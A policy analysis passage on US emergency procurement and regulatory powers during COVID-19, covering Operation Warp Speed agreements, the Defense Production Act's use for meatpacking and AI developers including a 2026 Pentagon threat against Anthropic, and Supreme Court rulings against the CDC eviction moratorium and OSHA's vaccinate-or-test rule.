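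The Army read these terms generously. Congress had never defined "prototype" in the statute, and in the U.S. Army Contracting Command's *Technical Direction Letter for Medical CRBN Defense Consortium (MCDC)* (2020), the "prototype" is a demonstration that Pfizer could manufacture 100 million doses under pandemic conditions. Pfizer, one of the world's largest drug companies, apparently counted as nontraditional. A company of any size passes the legal test if it has not recently held a defense contract subject to the full federal cost accounting standards.

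The generous reading of "prototype" later limited how the department could buy more doses. After a successful prototype, the department may award a production agreement without a new competition. But the prototype was the delivery of 100 million doses, and Pfizer had not finished delivering them when the government wanted more vaccine in December 2020. So the department bought the next 200 million doses through ordinary contracts.

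Before the pandemic, an under secretary of defense had to approve any prototype agreement above $500 million, and the Defense Department had to notify Congress at least 30 days in advance. The CARES Act let lower-ranking officials approve these agreements and let the department notify Congress afterward. The department used both exceptions for all five of its vaccine agreements, and notified the congressional committees within a week of each award.

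### How the money reached the companies

For four of the five vaccines, the Army worked through Advanced Technology International (ATI) rather than directly with the manufacturer. ATI was a private firm that managed a consortium of companies and passed government agreements and money to its members. The consortium focused on medical defense against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The Army had signed a 20-year agreement with the consortium in 2016, with an estimated ceiling of $10 billion. Pfizer and Novavax joined during the pandemic.

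Pfizer's award shows how the process worked. On June 9, 2020, the Army asked the consortium's members for proposals for large-scale vaccine manufacturing. ATI's job was to circulate such requests, collect the proposals and check that they were complete. Army officials evaluated the proposals, chose Pfizer and judged the price fair. On July 21, they directed ATI to issue Pfizer a $1.95 billion agreement. ATI received $97,500 for administration.

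According to NPR's *How Operation Warp Speed's Big Vaccine Contracts Could Stay Secret* (2020), nobody explicitly told ATI that it was working for Operation Warp Speed. Robert Tuohy, ATI's former chief operating officer, said the government came to ATI because the consortium already included the companies it needed.

GAO found that by March 2021 three departments had committed at least $12.5 billion to other transaction agreements for COVID-19, including $8.9 billion for vaccines. The Defense Department put $7.2 billion through ATI, which kept about 0.12 percent. Nearly all of the money went to five companies: Pfizer, Sanofi, Novavax, Janssen and Regeneron, which made an antibody treatment. But ATI appeared as the recipient of the full $7.2 billion in the federal spending database, which had no field for the companies that did the work.

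The departments also did not properly identify at least $1.6 billion of the $12.5 billion. Nearly all of this was health department money that officials recorded as ordinary contracts. The rest, about $78 million, was recorded as other transactions but without a COVID-19 label. Anyone searching the database for emergency spending outside the procurement rules would have missed both.

GAO made 14 recommendations, and by its count the agencies have carried out 12. The most useful change came in June 2022, when the database gained a way to list the consortium members behind an award. Four of the 12 count as done only because officials met, considered a system for tracking such agreements in national emergencies, and decided they did not need one. The two open recommendations concern oversight of firms like ATI, whose work comes close to decisions that only federal employees may make. The Defense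 Department planned to address this in 2026.

### What the public could not see or use

The middleman made it harder for outsiders to see the agreements, even after the government had awarded them. When NPR asked the health department for the $1.6 billion Novavax agreement, the department replied that it had "no records", because the agreement was between Novavax and ATI. Representative Lloyd Doggett also didn't know that some of the largest awards went through a third party when he helped draft a bill for a public database of COVID-19 spending, as NPR (2020) reported that October.

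The health department began publishing redacted versions of the vaccine contracts that autumn. A spokesman told NPR (2020) that officials were releasing them after appropriate review. Knowledge Ecology International, a nonprofit that works on intellectual property, has assembled a long public list of pandemic contracts, most of which it obtained through records requests and lawsuits.

Critics feared that the agreements would also leave out the public's usual rights in inventions it had paid for. Under the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, a company that makes an invention with federal money normally keeps the patent, but the government can "march in" and have it licensed to others if the company does not make the invention reasonably available. Kathryn Ardizzone, a lawyer at KEI, found that many early health department agreements weakened or omitted these terms. But Novavax's agreement appears to include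 march-in rights even though it went through ATI, according to NPR (2020).

March-in rights would probably have achieved little anyway. They apply only to inventions made under a federal award, and the companies had developed most of their vaccine technology before Warp Speed began. As of 2020, no agency had ever used them.

Manufacturing knowledge was the more serious gap, because a rival factory needs to know how to make a vaccine as well as have permission to make it. Janssen's agreement excluded production know-how and trade secrets from the data it had to share, according to NPR's *HHS Released More Coronavirus Vaccine Contracts As Election Results Unfolded*. The Defense Department's special clause, which only Pfizer avoided, did cover know-how, but only if a company decided to stop making or selling the vaccine or was heading for bankruptcy. According to GAO, the clause did not apply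 if a company had trouble with quality, the government wanted a second manufacturer to increase supply, or the company sharply raised its price on a later contract.

Officials answered that they expected competition among several vaccines to hold prices down, and that moving production to a new factory might take longer than buying more doses from another company. Both arguments depended on having more than one working vaccine, and officials were lucky to have two by Christmas.

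### The contamination at Emergent

Emergent BioSolutions had quality problems at its Baltimore factory, where the health department had reserved space in May 2020 through an order under a 2012 contract. Emergent made the active ingredient there for both Janssen's and AstraZeneca's vaccines. In early 2021, material from AstraZeneca's vaccine contaminated a batch of Janssen's, ruining up to 15 million doses. The factory then shut down for four months. A 2022 staff report from two House committees, *The Coronavirus Vaccine Manufacturing Failures of Emergent BioSolutions*, put the total loss from the company's quality failures at nearly 400 million doses.

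Warp Speed spread its risk across six vaccines, but made the mistake of relying on one factory with a weak quality record to make two of them, Janssen's and AstraZeneca's. It would be unfair to blame this failure on other transaction agreements, since the government reserved the factory under an older contract. Lack of access was not the obvious cause either, since Janssen and AstraZeneca had both agreed to let officials into their manufacturing facilities, while Pfizer had not and had no comparable failure.

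### How much speed the agreements bought

The main defense of the agreements is that they were fast. The six vaccine agreements that GAO timed took a median of 54 days from request to award. Earlier prototype agreements at the Defense Department had taken nearly 10 months, and contracts for weapons systems had taken about nine months.

The comparison overstates how much time other transactions save, because the pandemic agreements also had the government's full attention. Moderna's deal is a better test. It was an ordinary contract with all the standard clauses, and it took effect 30 days after the date of Moderna's proposal. The Army used an exception that allows agencies to skip full competition. Ordinary contracts can also let work begin before the two sides have settled every term, as the agreements with Sanofi, Novavax and AstraZeneca did. Some defense officials told GAO that other transactions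 are not always faster.

The agreements probably helped a little. The consortium gave the Army a list of companies and agreed terms to start from, and Pfizer might have refused a standard contract in July 2020 (though it accepted one in December). But most of the speed seems to have come from urgency, money and officials' willingness to accept losses. If so, the government could have moved nearly as fast while keeping better records and fewer secrets.

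The economics paper *Preparing for a Pandemic* (Ahuja et al., 2021) concludes that governments, including the American one, spent too little, because the lives and output lost in each month of delay were worth far more than additional factories would have cost. This makes Warp Speed's waste easier to accept, but it does not excuse the secrecy, which saved little time. The paper argues that a government that wants vaccines sooner should pay for factory capacity directly and bear most of the risk of failure, while keeping some reward for speed, and Moderna's contract came close to this.

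### Could the government buy AI safety this way?

The Defense Department already uses other transaction agreements for AI. In June 2025 it signed a prototype agreement with OpenAI worth up to $200 million, and in July it announced awards with the same ceiling to Anthropic, Google and xAI. The companies were to adapt their most capable models for military and administrative work. The four ceilings total $800 million, less than half of Pfizer's first award, and the department committed only about $2 million to OpenAI at signing.

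So this route is legally available, but these deals have little in common with Warp Speed's design. The models already existed, and the developers had private customers who mattered more to them than the department did. The government was buying a product for its own use, not taking on the risk of work that companies would otherwise have put off.

Operation Warp Speed could commit to buying vaccines in advance because a vaccine is easy to specify. The government could order by the dose, base the quantity on the size of the population, and rely on the FDA to decide whether the vaccine worked. It was also the only American buyer. Proposals for a similar push on AI meet these conditions to different degrees.

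In AI, security work comes closest to something a government could buy in advance, as it did with vaccines. *The Great Refactor* (Bradley and Sastry, 2025) proposes using AI to rewrite widely used open-source software in a programming language that rules out a common class of security flaws, with a goal of 100 million lines of code before 2030. A buyer can count the lines and test whether the new program behaves like the old one, so payment on delivery could work. Adoption would be harder, because the volunteers and companies who maintain the software would have to switch to the new version.

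*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (Thiergart et al., 2025) proposes a program to develop data centers that could keep the most capable state hackers away from AI models. The product would be a building with its hardware and software, and the likely buyers are AI developers and the government. Milestone payments like Moderna's would suit the program, since a developer has little reason to pay for protection that slows its work and that its competitors lack. A security test is weaker evidence than a vaccine trial, though. Hired attackers can show that a data center is insecure, but if they fail to get in, a foreign intelligence service might still succeed.

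Research on making AI systems do what people intend is much less like a vaccine. In *We Need a Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023), Hammond called for the government to bring the leading developers together, have them share their plans in confidence and run risky experiments in secure government facilities. Such a project would not produce anything the government could order by the unit, and no agency could certify that it had succeeded. The government could pay for research and computing time, and could back several approaches at once, as Warp Speed did. But promising to buy the result would make little sense, because the main users of a safety method would be the developers, and an offer to buy it would not make them use it.

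Robin Feldman, a law professor, objected to the same comparison when the Trump administration applied it to Warp Speed. She told NPR that a better model was penicillin in the Second World War, when the government helped create an industry. For AI, that would mean paying many companies to build security tools and testing services. This aim is more modest than Hammond's, but purchase contracts can serve it.

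Preparation would matter more than the choice of legal form. The Army could move in weeks partly because it had signed its agreement with the consortium four years earlier. The government could sign a similar agreement with security firms and AI developers before a crisis, setting prices, access for inspectors and publication rules in advance. A defense agreement would need some link to military effectiveness, so work for hospitals or power companies might need another sponsor. The Department of Homeland Security, which had its own authority for research and prototype agreements during the pandemic, would be the natural sponsor if Congress keeps that authority in force.

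## Where the Defense Production Act stops: meatpacking and AI developers

Operation Warp Speed's purchase agreements bound only the companies that chose to sign them. The Defense Production Act (DPA) can also bind unwilling companies, so officials have tried to use it even when they had nothing to buy. President Trump invoked it in April 2020 to keep meat plants open. Since then, one administration has used it to make AI developers report on their largest models, and another has threatened to use it to change a developer's terms.

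### What the meat order did

By late April 2020, COVID-19 was spreading fast in slaughterhouses, where people work close together for long hours. *Lest We Forget* (Enger 2025), a law review article about the order, cites a count of 3,963 infected workers and 27 deaths by April 27. Many plants had shut, some because of state action. On April 26, John H. Tyson, the chairman of Tyson Foods, took out full-page newspaper advertisements warning that the closures threatened the nation's food supply.

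Trump signed his order two days later, and the Federal Register published it as *Executive Order 13917* (2020). The order finds that meat and poultry meet the Act's test for controlling a civilian market, which requires that a material be scarce and critical and that the government be unable to secure it otherwise without serious disruption and hardship. It gives the agriculture secretary the president's power to prioritize contracts and to allocate materials, services and facilities. It also directs the secretary to "take all appropriate action" to ensure that processors keep operating in line with CDC and OSHA guidance.

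The order gave no instruction to any company, though people often describe it as an order to keep the plants open. It set no quantities or delivery dates. It excluded employment contracts, so the secretary could not use it to make anyone work. It did not make the safety guidance binding or mention lawsuits. Fawell and Eyink (2020), in *President Trump Issues Executive Order Invoking Defense Production Act*, told clients the next day that the government could now prioritize and allocate meat "should it wish to do so."

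The Agriculture Department never did, and Secretary Sonny Perdue sent letters instead. On May 5 he told governors and meat companies that closed plants without a clear reopening date should send him their written safety plans and reopen as soon as they could. He added that further action under the Act was under consideration. Three days later he announced that 14 large plants were reopening, including seven owned by Tyson. By June 9 the industry was running at more than 95 percent of the previous year's level. None of the priority ratings that GAO counted during the pandemic was for meat.

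The letters may well have worked as intended, as Enger concludes, but the companies were losing money on closed plants and had lobbied for help. Industry representatives had sent officials a draft order about a week earlier, and the final version closely resembled it. The reopenings are therefore weak evidence of whether the government could have forced an unwilling company to operate. The letters probably put more pressure on governors and local health officials, since the order criticizes state actions for closing large plants and possibly conflicting with federal guidance.

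### Food supply or liability?

The administration justified the order as a way to protect the food supply. According to the order, closing one large beef plant can deprive the country of more than 10 million servings in a day. In a fact sheet, the White House promised Americans a reliable supply of beef, pork and poultry, and said that processors would keep following the latest federal guidelines to protect their workers.

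Enger argues that the administration misunderstood the Act twice, first by using it too slowly to get protective equipment and then by using it for meatpacking in a way that put profits ahead of workers. Trump told reporters on the day he signed the meatpacking order that he was working with Tyson and that the order would "solve any liability problems," which is the best evidence about motive.

The two motives are compatible, since a president can worry about meat shortages and also want to protect a company from lawsuits. Enger accepts that keeping plants running mattered for food and jobs, but says the government should have required and enforced worker protections at the same time. That was feasible, since some Nebraska plants adopted universal masking and physical barriers, and a study Enger cites found significantly fewer infections at 62 percent of them afterward.

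Enger is less convincing on the order's effect on workers' health. The article shows that reopenings coincided with more illness and death, but infections were already surging in March and April, and plants that had never closed had outbreaks too. The timing alone doesn't show how many people fell ill because of the order.

### The companies' defense in court

Trump's order was supposed to solve the liability problem through the Act's shield against damages, which covers anything that results "directly or indirectly" from complying with an order. But the shield protects a company only if the government has given that company an order.

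Families of workers who had died sued Tyson in state courts. One group of lawsuits concerned its pork plant in Waterloo, Iowa, where at least 1,000 workers tested positive. These families alleged that people worked elbow to elbow, mostly without face coverings, and that a manager organized a betting pool on how many would catch the virus.

Tyson moved the cases to federal court. Federal law allows this when a defendant is sued for acts done under a federal officer's direction and has a plausible federal defense. Tyson cited the executive order and the Act's liability shield.

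Two federal appeals courts sent the cases back. The Eighth Circuit decided *Buljic v. Tyson Foods* in December 2021. The workers in that case had caught the virus before Trump signed the order on April 28, so Tyson could not have been following the order when it made decisions about their treatment. For the earlier weeks, Tyson cited its contacts with federal officials and the government's classification of food production as critical infrastructure, but the court held that neither amounted to working under federal direction. The Fifth Circuit reached the same result for Texas plants in *Glenn v. Tyson Foods* in July 2022. It found that the government had strongly encouraged Tyson to stay open but had never ordered it to.

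These rulings settled which courts would hear the cases, and left Tyson's liability to the state courts. But their reasoning makes the shield harder to rely on, because a company that officials only encouraged to do something will struggle to show that it was complying with an order.

The order's vagueness also protected the government. Enger suggests that workers might have challenged the order for denying them due process or for exceeding the president's powers under the Act. Either challenge would have been difficult, because a worker has to show that the order caused the injury, and it didn't command any plant to do anything.

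### Obtaining goods and regulating conduct

Title I of the Act lets the government give an order a priority rating, which requires a factory to fill it before other orders. This worked for masks because the government was competing with other buyers for the same supply. Meat plants had plenty of orders but lacked healthy workers and, in some places, permission to open, and a priority rating could not provide either.

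The central dispute in April 2020 was over how the plants should operate: how far apart people stood, what they wore, how fast the line ran and whether the sick stayed home. Congress gave OSHA the power to regulate such things, and states have their own public health powers. The DPA sets no workplace safety standards and provides no inspectors, so the order's safety content had to come from guidance that companies were free to ignore.

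Most uses of the Act are much closer to what it was designed for. In June 2026, the president found that limits on weapons production might threaten national defense, according to Reuters' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act for munitions, supply chains* (2026). The finding made voluntary agreements among manufacturers possible. The scarce items included solid rocket motors, igniters and guidance systems, all of which the government buys.

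The boundary between goods and conduct is less clear in the statute than in these examples. The president can allocate "services" and "facilities" as well as materials, and has wide discretion to decide what national defense requires. James Baker, a former national security lawyer and military appeals judge, relied on that breadth in *A DPA for the 21st Century*, a 2021 paper for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. He argued that the Act could help the government develop and govern AI if Congress updated it and presidents used all of it. He also wanted people to debate its limits before a crisis.

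Baker's claims about development are well supported, because chips, buildings and electrical equipment are ordinary industrial goods, and the government can use Title III to pay for more of them. Governing AI with the Act is harder. Voluntary agreements could let developers coordinate on a danger, but no developer has to join one. To control how an unwilling company trains or releases a model, officials would have to present a rule about conduct as an order for a product or service.

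### The duty to report on large models

The Act's power to gather information is the main exception, because it lets the government require something of a company without buying anything. President Biden used this power in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies training, or planning to train, very large AI models. The companies had to describe the training, how they protected the model's weights, and the results of tests in which people deliberately tried to make the model do harm.

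The reporting duty covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, more than any publicly known model had used at the time. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies also had to report any very large computing clusters they had.

Title VII lets the president require reports and inspect records to administer the Act, and this power expressly covers studies of whether American industry can support national defense. Supporters of requiring AI developers to report safety tests could argue that advanced AI models are now part of that industry and that the military needs to know whether they are secure and reliable. Critics objected that Congress meant the power for surveys of industrial capacity, and that a continuing duty to hand over test results looked more like the start of a regulatory system.

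The Act's text seems to support the government's authority to survey computing capacity or security. Its authority to require recurring safety reports is more doubtful, though a link to military use would strengthen the case. No court decided the question. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finalized the rule when Trump revoked the executive order on January 20, 2025.

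Even if the reporting duty was lawful, it would not have stopped a dangerous release. A developer whose model failed every safety test had to report the failures but could still release the model. The report would have alerted officials to the danger, but they would have needed another law to intervene.

This modest power could have been useful in meatpacking. The meat order gave the agriculture secretary the same authority to collect information, and he could probably have used it to require every plant to report infections and missing protective equipment. But his letters asked only closed plants for their safety plans, so plants that were still running, where workers were still being exposed, didn't have to send anything.

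### The threat against Anthropic

In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Act directly on an AI developer, Anthropic. The company was supplying its model Claude to the department but did not allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until February 27 to permit all lawful uses. Grantham-Philips (2026), in *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*, notes that chief executive Dario Amodei had repeatedly raised ethical concerns about unchecked government use of AI.

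Hegseth threatened either to use the DPA to compel Anthropic or to declare it a risk to the department's supply chain. Amodei replied that these threats contradicted each other, since the supply chain label treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and using the DPA treated its model as essential to national security.

The Pentagon could have compelled an AI developer to act only under Title I, because Title III provides funding and the information power only lets the government collect reports. The strength of its case would have depended on exactly what it ordered.

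The government could have ordered the existing model without the two restrictions. In favor of such an order, the Act allows the president to require a company to accept and perform a contract, Claude was already on sale to the department, and the military does not normally let a supplier decide how it uses what it buys. But the rules for rated orders allow a supplier to refuse a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could call the restrictions regular terms if it applied such limits to its customers generally. The government might answer that "terms of sale" means matters like price and payment, or it could try to rewrite the rules, since it issues them.

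An order to retrain Claude so that it stopped declining certain requests would have had a much weaker legal basis. A supplier can refuse to provide something it does not sell, and Anthropic did not sell such a model. The company could also have argued that the government was forcing it to create speech. The department would have been directing how a developer designs its product, which goes far beyond requiring the developer to serve the government first.

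The courts never had to choose, because when Anthropic refused, the Pentagon did not carry out its DPA threat and used the supply-chain designation instead. Perdue's equally vague threat in 2020 had seemed to succeed within days, but he was pressing companies to do what they already wanted. Anthropic opposed what Hegseth was demanding, so he would have needed a power that courts would uphold.

### Putting power equipment first in line

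Ratings would fit a different AI problem, the shortage of data center equipment, much better. Buyers can wait years for some of the turbines, transformers and switchgear that data centers need. Several proposals would use Title I to put data center projects ahead of other customers. A transformer is a definite product with a price and a delivery date, so a rated order for one works the same way as a rated order for masks.

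The Act has an energy provision that lets the president prioritize equipment that is scarce and essential for building or maintaining energy facilities, if the government cannot reasonably achieve this in another way. During an electricity and gas crisis in January 2001, Presidents Clinton and Bush used the Act to make suppliers keep selling natural gas to Pacific Gas and Electric, a California utility that was close to insolvency.

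The government has already begun to use the Act's money for energy. The Congressional Research Service describes a series of determinations in April 2026 that invoked Title III for energy projects, including one finding that natural gas pipelines, processing and storage are essential to national defense. This funding could eventually add supply, while a priority rating on a turbine would only change who gets it.

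Some other buyer, perhaps a town replacing a transformer after a storm or a hospital adding a wing, would therefore have to wait longer, as patients taking Tepezza did in 2021. If the government gave every large data center project a priority rating, the projects would soon be competing with equal priority, as the makers of masks and ventilators did for meltblown fabric. Ratings also have little force over foreign factories, and the United States imports many of its largest transformers.

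The law may allow the government to favor a project that doesn't deserve it. A data center for military work is easy to connect to national defense. It is harder to make that connection for one that mainly serves a company's paying customers, though the law's definition of defense includes protecting critical infrastructure and officials have read it generously. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) objects that presidents of both parties have used an expanding idea of national defense to turn a wartime law into a general tool for subsidizing favored industries.

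His objection is somewhat persuasive here, because AI companies can already pay high prices for equipment, and a rating would let them get it ahead of other customers without paying extra. A rating would be easier to justify in an emergency if it served a definite public purpose, such as restoring power to a facility the government needs to defend networks.

### How long the Act lasts

The Act is in force until December 11, 2026. A stopgap funding law, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), moved its expiry date from September 30. The president signed that law on September 2, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026).

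Another stopgap funding bill is likely. Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, reported on November 30 that lawmakers expected to extend funding into February or March but had not yet passed a bill. A funding bill renews the Act only if Congress includes a provision to do so.

During a lapse, agencies cannot issue new rated contracts or add ratings to existing unrated ones, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's guide, *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. They can arguably still place rated orders under contracts that already have a rating. The power to demand information would also lapse, because it is not among the four provisions that the Congressional Research Service lists as permanent. An administration that planned to use this power to get emergency reports from AI developers could therefore lack it when needed.

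The longer renewal pending in the House, H.R. 7688, would also limit the president's use of Title I priority ratings to addressing a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41–0 in April 2026, but it had no companion bill in the Senate by mid-August.

Under that bill, the Pentagon could not threaten a developer with Title I in an ordinary contract dispute unless the president tied the order to an emergency. Presidents declare national emergencies easily, so this condition would do little to stop a determined one. Read literally, the condition could also apply to the Defense Department's routine rated orders, the Act's oldest and least controversial use.

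## Two commands the Supreme Court stopped

The Defense Production Act sets no rules of conduct, but other statutes let agencies make them. Two agencies used such statutes to issue the most sweeping commands of the pandemic. The CDC based its eviction moratorium on a communicable disease law, and OSHA based its vaccinate-or-test rule on a workplace safety law. Both laws describe the agency's power broadly, but the Supreme Court stopped each measure by six votes to three because the majority thought the agency had probably claimed more power than Congress had given it.

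| | Eviction moratorium | Vaccinate-or-test rule |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | CDC | OSHA |
| Statute | Public Health Service Act, 1944 | Occupational Safety and Health Act, 1970 |
| Who had to obey | Landlords | Employers with 100 or more employees |
| People affected | 6 to 17 million tenants at risk of eviction | 84.2 million employees |
| First issued | September 2020 | November 2021 |
| Supreme Court ruling | August 26, 2021 | January 13, 2022 |

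### From Congress's moratorium to the CDC's

In March 2020 the CARES Act halted evictions for 120 days at rental properties that had federally backed loans or took part in federal assistance programs. The loans alone covered about 12.3 million homes, or 28 percent of renters, according to the CDC's *Temporary Halt in Residential Evictions To Prevent the Further Spread of COVID-19* (2020). The protection lapsed on July 24, and Congress did not renew it. After talks on another relief package stalled, President Trump signed executive actions that purported to extend some kinds of aid without Congress, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2020).

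The CDC then issued its own moratorium, which took effect on September 4. It covered rental homes almost everywhere, with or without federal support, except in places whose own rules protected tenants at least as well. Tenants had to sign a declaration, under penalty of perjury, that they met an income requirement, had lost income or faced extraordinary medical bills, had looked for government help, were paying what they could, and would probably become homeless or have to move into crowded housing if evicted. Most met the income requirement if they expected to earn no more than $99,000 that year. Tenants still owed their rent, and landlords could charge interest on late payments and evict for other reasons, such as crime or property damage.

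The CDC cited an estimate that 30 to 40 million people could be at risk of eviction without state and local protections, compared with about 900,000 renters evicted in a normal year. About a third of renters said they would move in with friends or family if evicted, and the virus spread easily within households. Roughly 15 percent of U.S. moves cross a state line, which mattered because the CDC's power concerns disease that spreads between states.

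In December 2020 Congress extended the moratorium by one month and provided $25 billion in rental aid. The CDC extended it three more times, until July 31, 2021, and Congress added another $21.55 billion in aid.

Realtor associations and property managers from Alabama and Georgia had meanwhile sued. On May 5, 2021, a federal trial court in Washington ruled that the CDC had no power to impose the moratorium, but it stayed its own judgment, so the moratorium continued during the appeal. In June the Supreme Court left that stay in place by five votes to four. Justice Kavanaugh voted with the majority even though he thought the moratorium unlawful, because it had only a few weeks left and he wanted that time used to distribute the rental aid. Since the other four justices had voted to lift the stay, another extension would probably fail.

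The moratorium expired on July 31, when an estimated 6.5 million renter households were behind on rent, according to *CDC Announces Targeted Eviction Moratorium Through October 3* (2021) by the National Low Income Housing Coalition, an advocacy group. Three days later the CDC issued a new one. Its *Temporary Halt in Residential Evictions in Communities With Substantial or High Transmission* (2021) cited the Delta variant as the reason, which had helped push daily cases from 19,000 on July 1 to 103,000 on July 30. The new order applied only in counties where the virus was spreading fast, but more than 80 percent of counties already qualified.

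The realtors went back to court the next day. The trial judge agreed that they should win but felt bound by the appeals court, which had earlier let the stay stand. On August 26, 2021, the U.S. Supreme Court lifted the stay in *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services*, and the moratorium ended.

### Fumigation, pest extermination and "other measures"

The CDC relied on section 361(a) of the Public Health Service Act. The first sentence of that section lets the Surgeon General, with the health secretary's approval, make whatever regulations "in his judgment are necessary" to stop communicable diseases from entering the country or spreading between states. The second sentence lists what he may provide for: inspection, fumigation, disinfection, sanitation, pest extermination, the destruction of infected animals or articles, and "other measures, as in his judgment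 may be necessary." The health department has passed this power on to the CDC.

The government argued that the first sentence authorized the moratorium because the CDC had judged it necessary. The U.S. Supreme Court majority read the two sentences together and took the list to show the kinds of measures Congress had in mind. The listed measures all find, isolate or destroy the disease itself. A moratorium limits the spread less directly, by preventing evictions after which some tenants would move to another state and some of those would carry the virus with them. Officials had also used the section modestly since 1944, mostly to quarantine infected people and ban the sale of animals that carry disease, such as small turtles.

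Justice Breyer, writing for the three dissenters, thought the majority was wrong to read the second sentence as limiting the first. He read it as adding to the first, and one of the law's main drafters had told a House committee that its purpose was to authorize inspections and other enforcement steps expressly. As a precedent for controlling evictions to fight disease, Breyer cited a 1920 *New York Times* report that a health department had forbidden landlords to remove influenza and pneumonia patients without its permission. Nobody disputed that the CDC could impose quarantines, which arguably restrict people more than a limit on evictions does.

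Breyer has the better argument about the words "other measures", which are an odd way to end a list meant to confine an agency, and the majority said little about them. But his examples also support the majority's distinction. A quarantine applies to people who are or may be infected, and the 1920 order protected patients. The CDC's moratorium protected tenants because they could not pay, and most of them were presumably healthy.

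The majority was also troubled that the only limit the government could name on the power was that the CDC had to consider a measure necessary. It asked whether the agency could require free grocery deliveries for the sick, or free computers and internet service so that people could work from home. Breyer did not address these examples in his dissent.

Congress's one-month extension gave the dissenters another argument, because the law referred to the CDC's order as one issued under section 361. The CDC went further, describing the extension as approval of its legal authority. The majority counted Congress's later inaction against the CDC, since Congress had known for weeks that a further extension would almost surely need a new law and had not passed one. A one-month extension in a large spending bill is weak support for the orders that followed, though it does show that Congress knew what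 the CDC was doing and did not object.

### The workplace vaccine rule

Under section 6(c)(1) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act, OSHA must issue an emergency temporary standard if it finds that employees face "grave danger" from toxic or physically harmful substances or agents, or from new hazards, and that an emergency standard is "necessary" to protect them. Grave danger is a stricter test than the "significant risk" that a permanent standard requires.

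OSHA's *COVID-19 Vaccination and Testing; Emergency Temporary Standard* (2021) took effect on November 5, 2021. Employers with at least 100 employees had to either require vaccination or let unvaccinated staff choose weekly tests and a mask at work. They also had to record who was vaccinated and give employees up to four hours of paid time for each dose, but they did not have to pay for the tests. Most duties began on January 10, 2022, and the testing requirement was due to follow on February 9, according to *Supreme Court Stays OSHA “Vaccinate or Test” Emergency Temporary Standard* (Paretti, Mishra and Ramchandani-Raj, 2022).

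OSHA argued that the virus posed a grave danger, citing more than 725,000 American deaths in under two years and evidence that it spread in workplaces, where unvaccinated people were much more likely to catch it and pass it on. It argued that the rule was necessary because vaccination was the most effective control available, and because existing rules, guidance and employers' general duty to keep workplaces safe had proved inadequate. It estimated that the rule would save more than 6,500 lives and prevent more than 250,000 hospitalizations over six months.

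The rule covered two-thirds of private-sector workers. OSHA chose the 100-employee threshold mainly because it was confident that larger employers had the staff and systems to comply quickly. The agency also said that the deadliest outbreaks could happen in the largest facilities, but a firm's size is a crude measure of danger, since the rule covered an insurance company with 100 employees but not a packing plant with 90.

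Opponents across the country immediately challenged the rule in court. One appeals court suspended it the day after its publication. Another, chosen to hear all the cases together, restored it on December 17. A small-business association and a group of states then went to the Supreme Court. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Stays OSHA Vaccination and Testing Standard* (2022) summarizes the decision in their case, *National Federation of Independent Business v. OSHA*. The majority held that the Act lets OSHA set workplace safety standards, which do not include "broad public health measures." It reasoned that people could also catch COVID-19 at home, at school or at a sporting event, and that if OSHA could regulate such a risk just because people also face it at work, it could regulate almost anything.

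The dissenters, again Justices Breyer, Sotomayor and Kagan, replied that the rule "perfectly fits" the Act. They said the virus was both a new hazard and a physically harmful agent, and that the majority did not deny it put millions of employees in grave danger. They also argued that nothing in the Act confines OSHA to dangers that exist only at work. This is a strong reading of the text, because fires and loud noise are dangerous at home too, and few people would conclude that OSHA can't regulate them in a factory.

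The majority's distinction is more persuasive as a criticism of this particular rule. OSHA regulates fire risk in a factory by controlling its exits, alarms and storage. The vaccine rule left out distancing, barriers, ventilation and sanitation, because OSHA wanted more information before imposing them on every industry the rule covered. Because the rule was so broad, OSHA had to rely on the controls that depended least on any particular workplace, which made it look like general public health policy.

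### When an agency needs clear permission

The major questions doctrine requires an agency to have clear authorization from Congress to exercise powers of vast economic and political significance. Courts normally look for the best reading of a statute. When the doctrine applies, a merely plausible reading is not enough for the agency to win, because the court expects Congress to have been explicit about so large a power.

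In the eviction case the doctrine was a second line of argument. The majority had already rejected the CDC's reading of section 361, and added that the scale of the claimed power would count against the agency even if the text were unclear. The U.S. Supreme Court gave several reasons for thinking the question major:

- At least 80 percent of the country fell under the moratorium, including between 6 and 17 million tenants at risk of eviction.
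- Congress had provided nearly $50 billion in rental aid, which the majority took as a reasonable measure of the economic impact because the parties disagreed about what the moratorium cost landlords.
- The relationship between landlord and tenant is traditionally a matter for state law.
- No earlier regulation under the section had come close to this size.
- Violators faced criminal penalties.

On the last point, the majority cited a fine of up to $250,000 and a year in jail, but the CDC order reserved that fine for violations that resulted in a death. Landlords still faced severe penalties for other violations, with fines of up to $100,000 for a person, with or without the year in jail, and $200,000 for a company.

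In the OSHA case, the majority used the same reasoning without naming the doctrine. Justice Gorsuch named it in a separate opinion that Justices Thomas and Alito joined. According to the Congressional Research Service, he argued that OSHA was trying to resolve a question of vast national significance and that Congress had not clearly given it the power to do so. The Court has since used the doctrine against other agencies.

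The Court didn't say in either decision how many people or how much money makes a question major, so an agency can't be sure in advance whether it needs explicit permission. The doctrine also fits awkwardly with emergency laws, which Congress writes in general terms because it can't predict the next emergency. A large emergency calls for a large response, so a court will tend to see an agency's response to a new and widespread danger as a claim to a new and sweeping power.

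Defenders of the doctrine can answer that a power without limits would leave Congress nothing to decide, and that Congress had time to decide in both cases. The CDC acted after Congress's own moratorium had lapsed, and repeatedly extended its order for most of a year. OSHA issued its rule 20 months after the president declared a national emergency. This answer would be weaker in the first week of a crisis, before Congress has had a real chance to act, and neither case arose in that situation.

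### Experts, judges and the cost of delay

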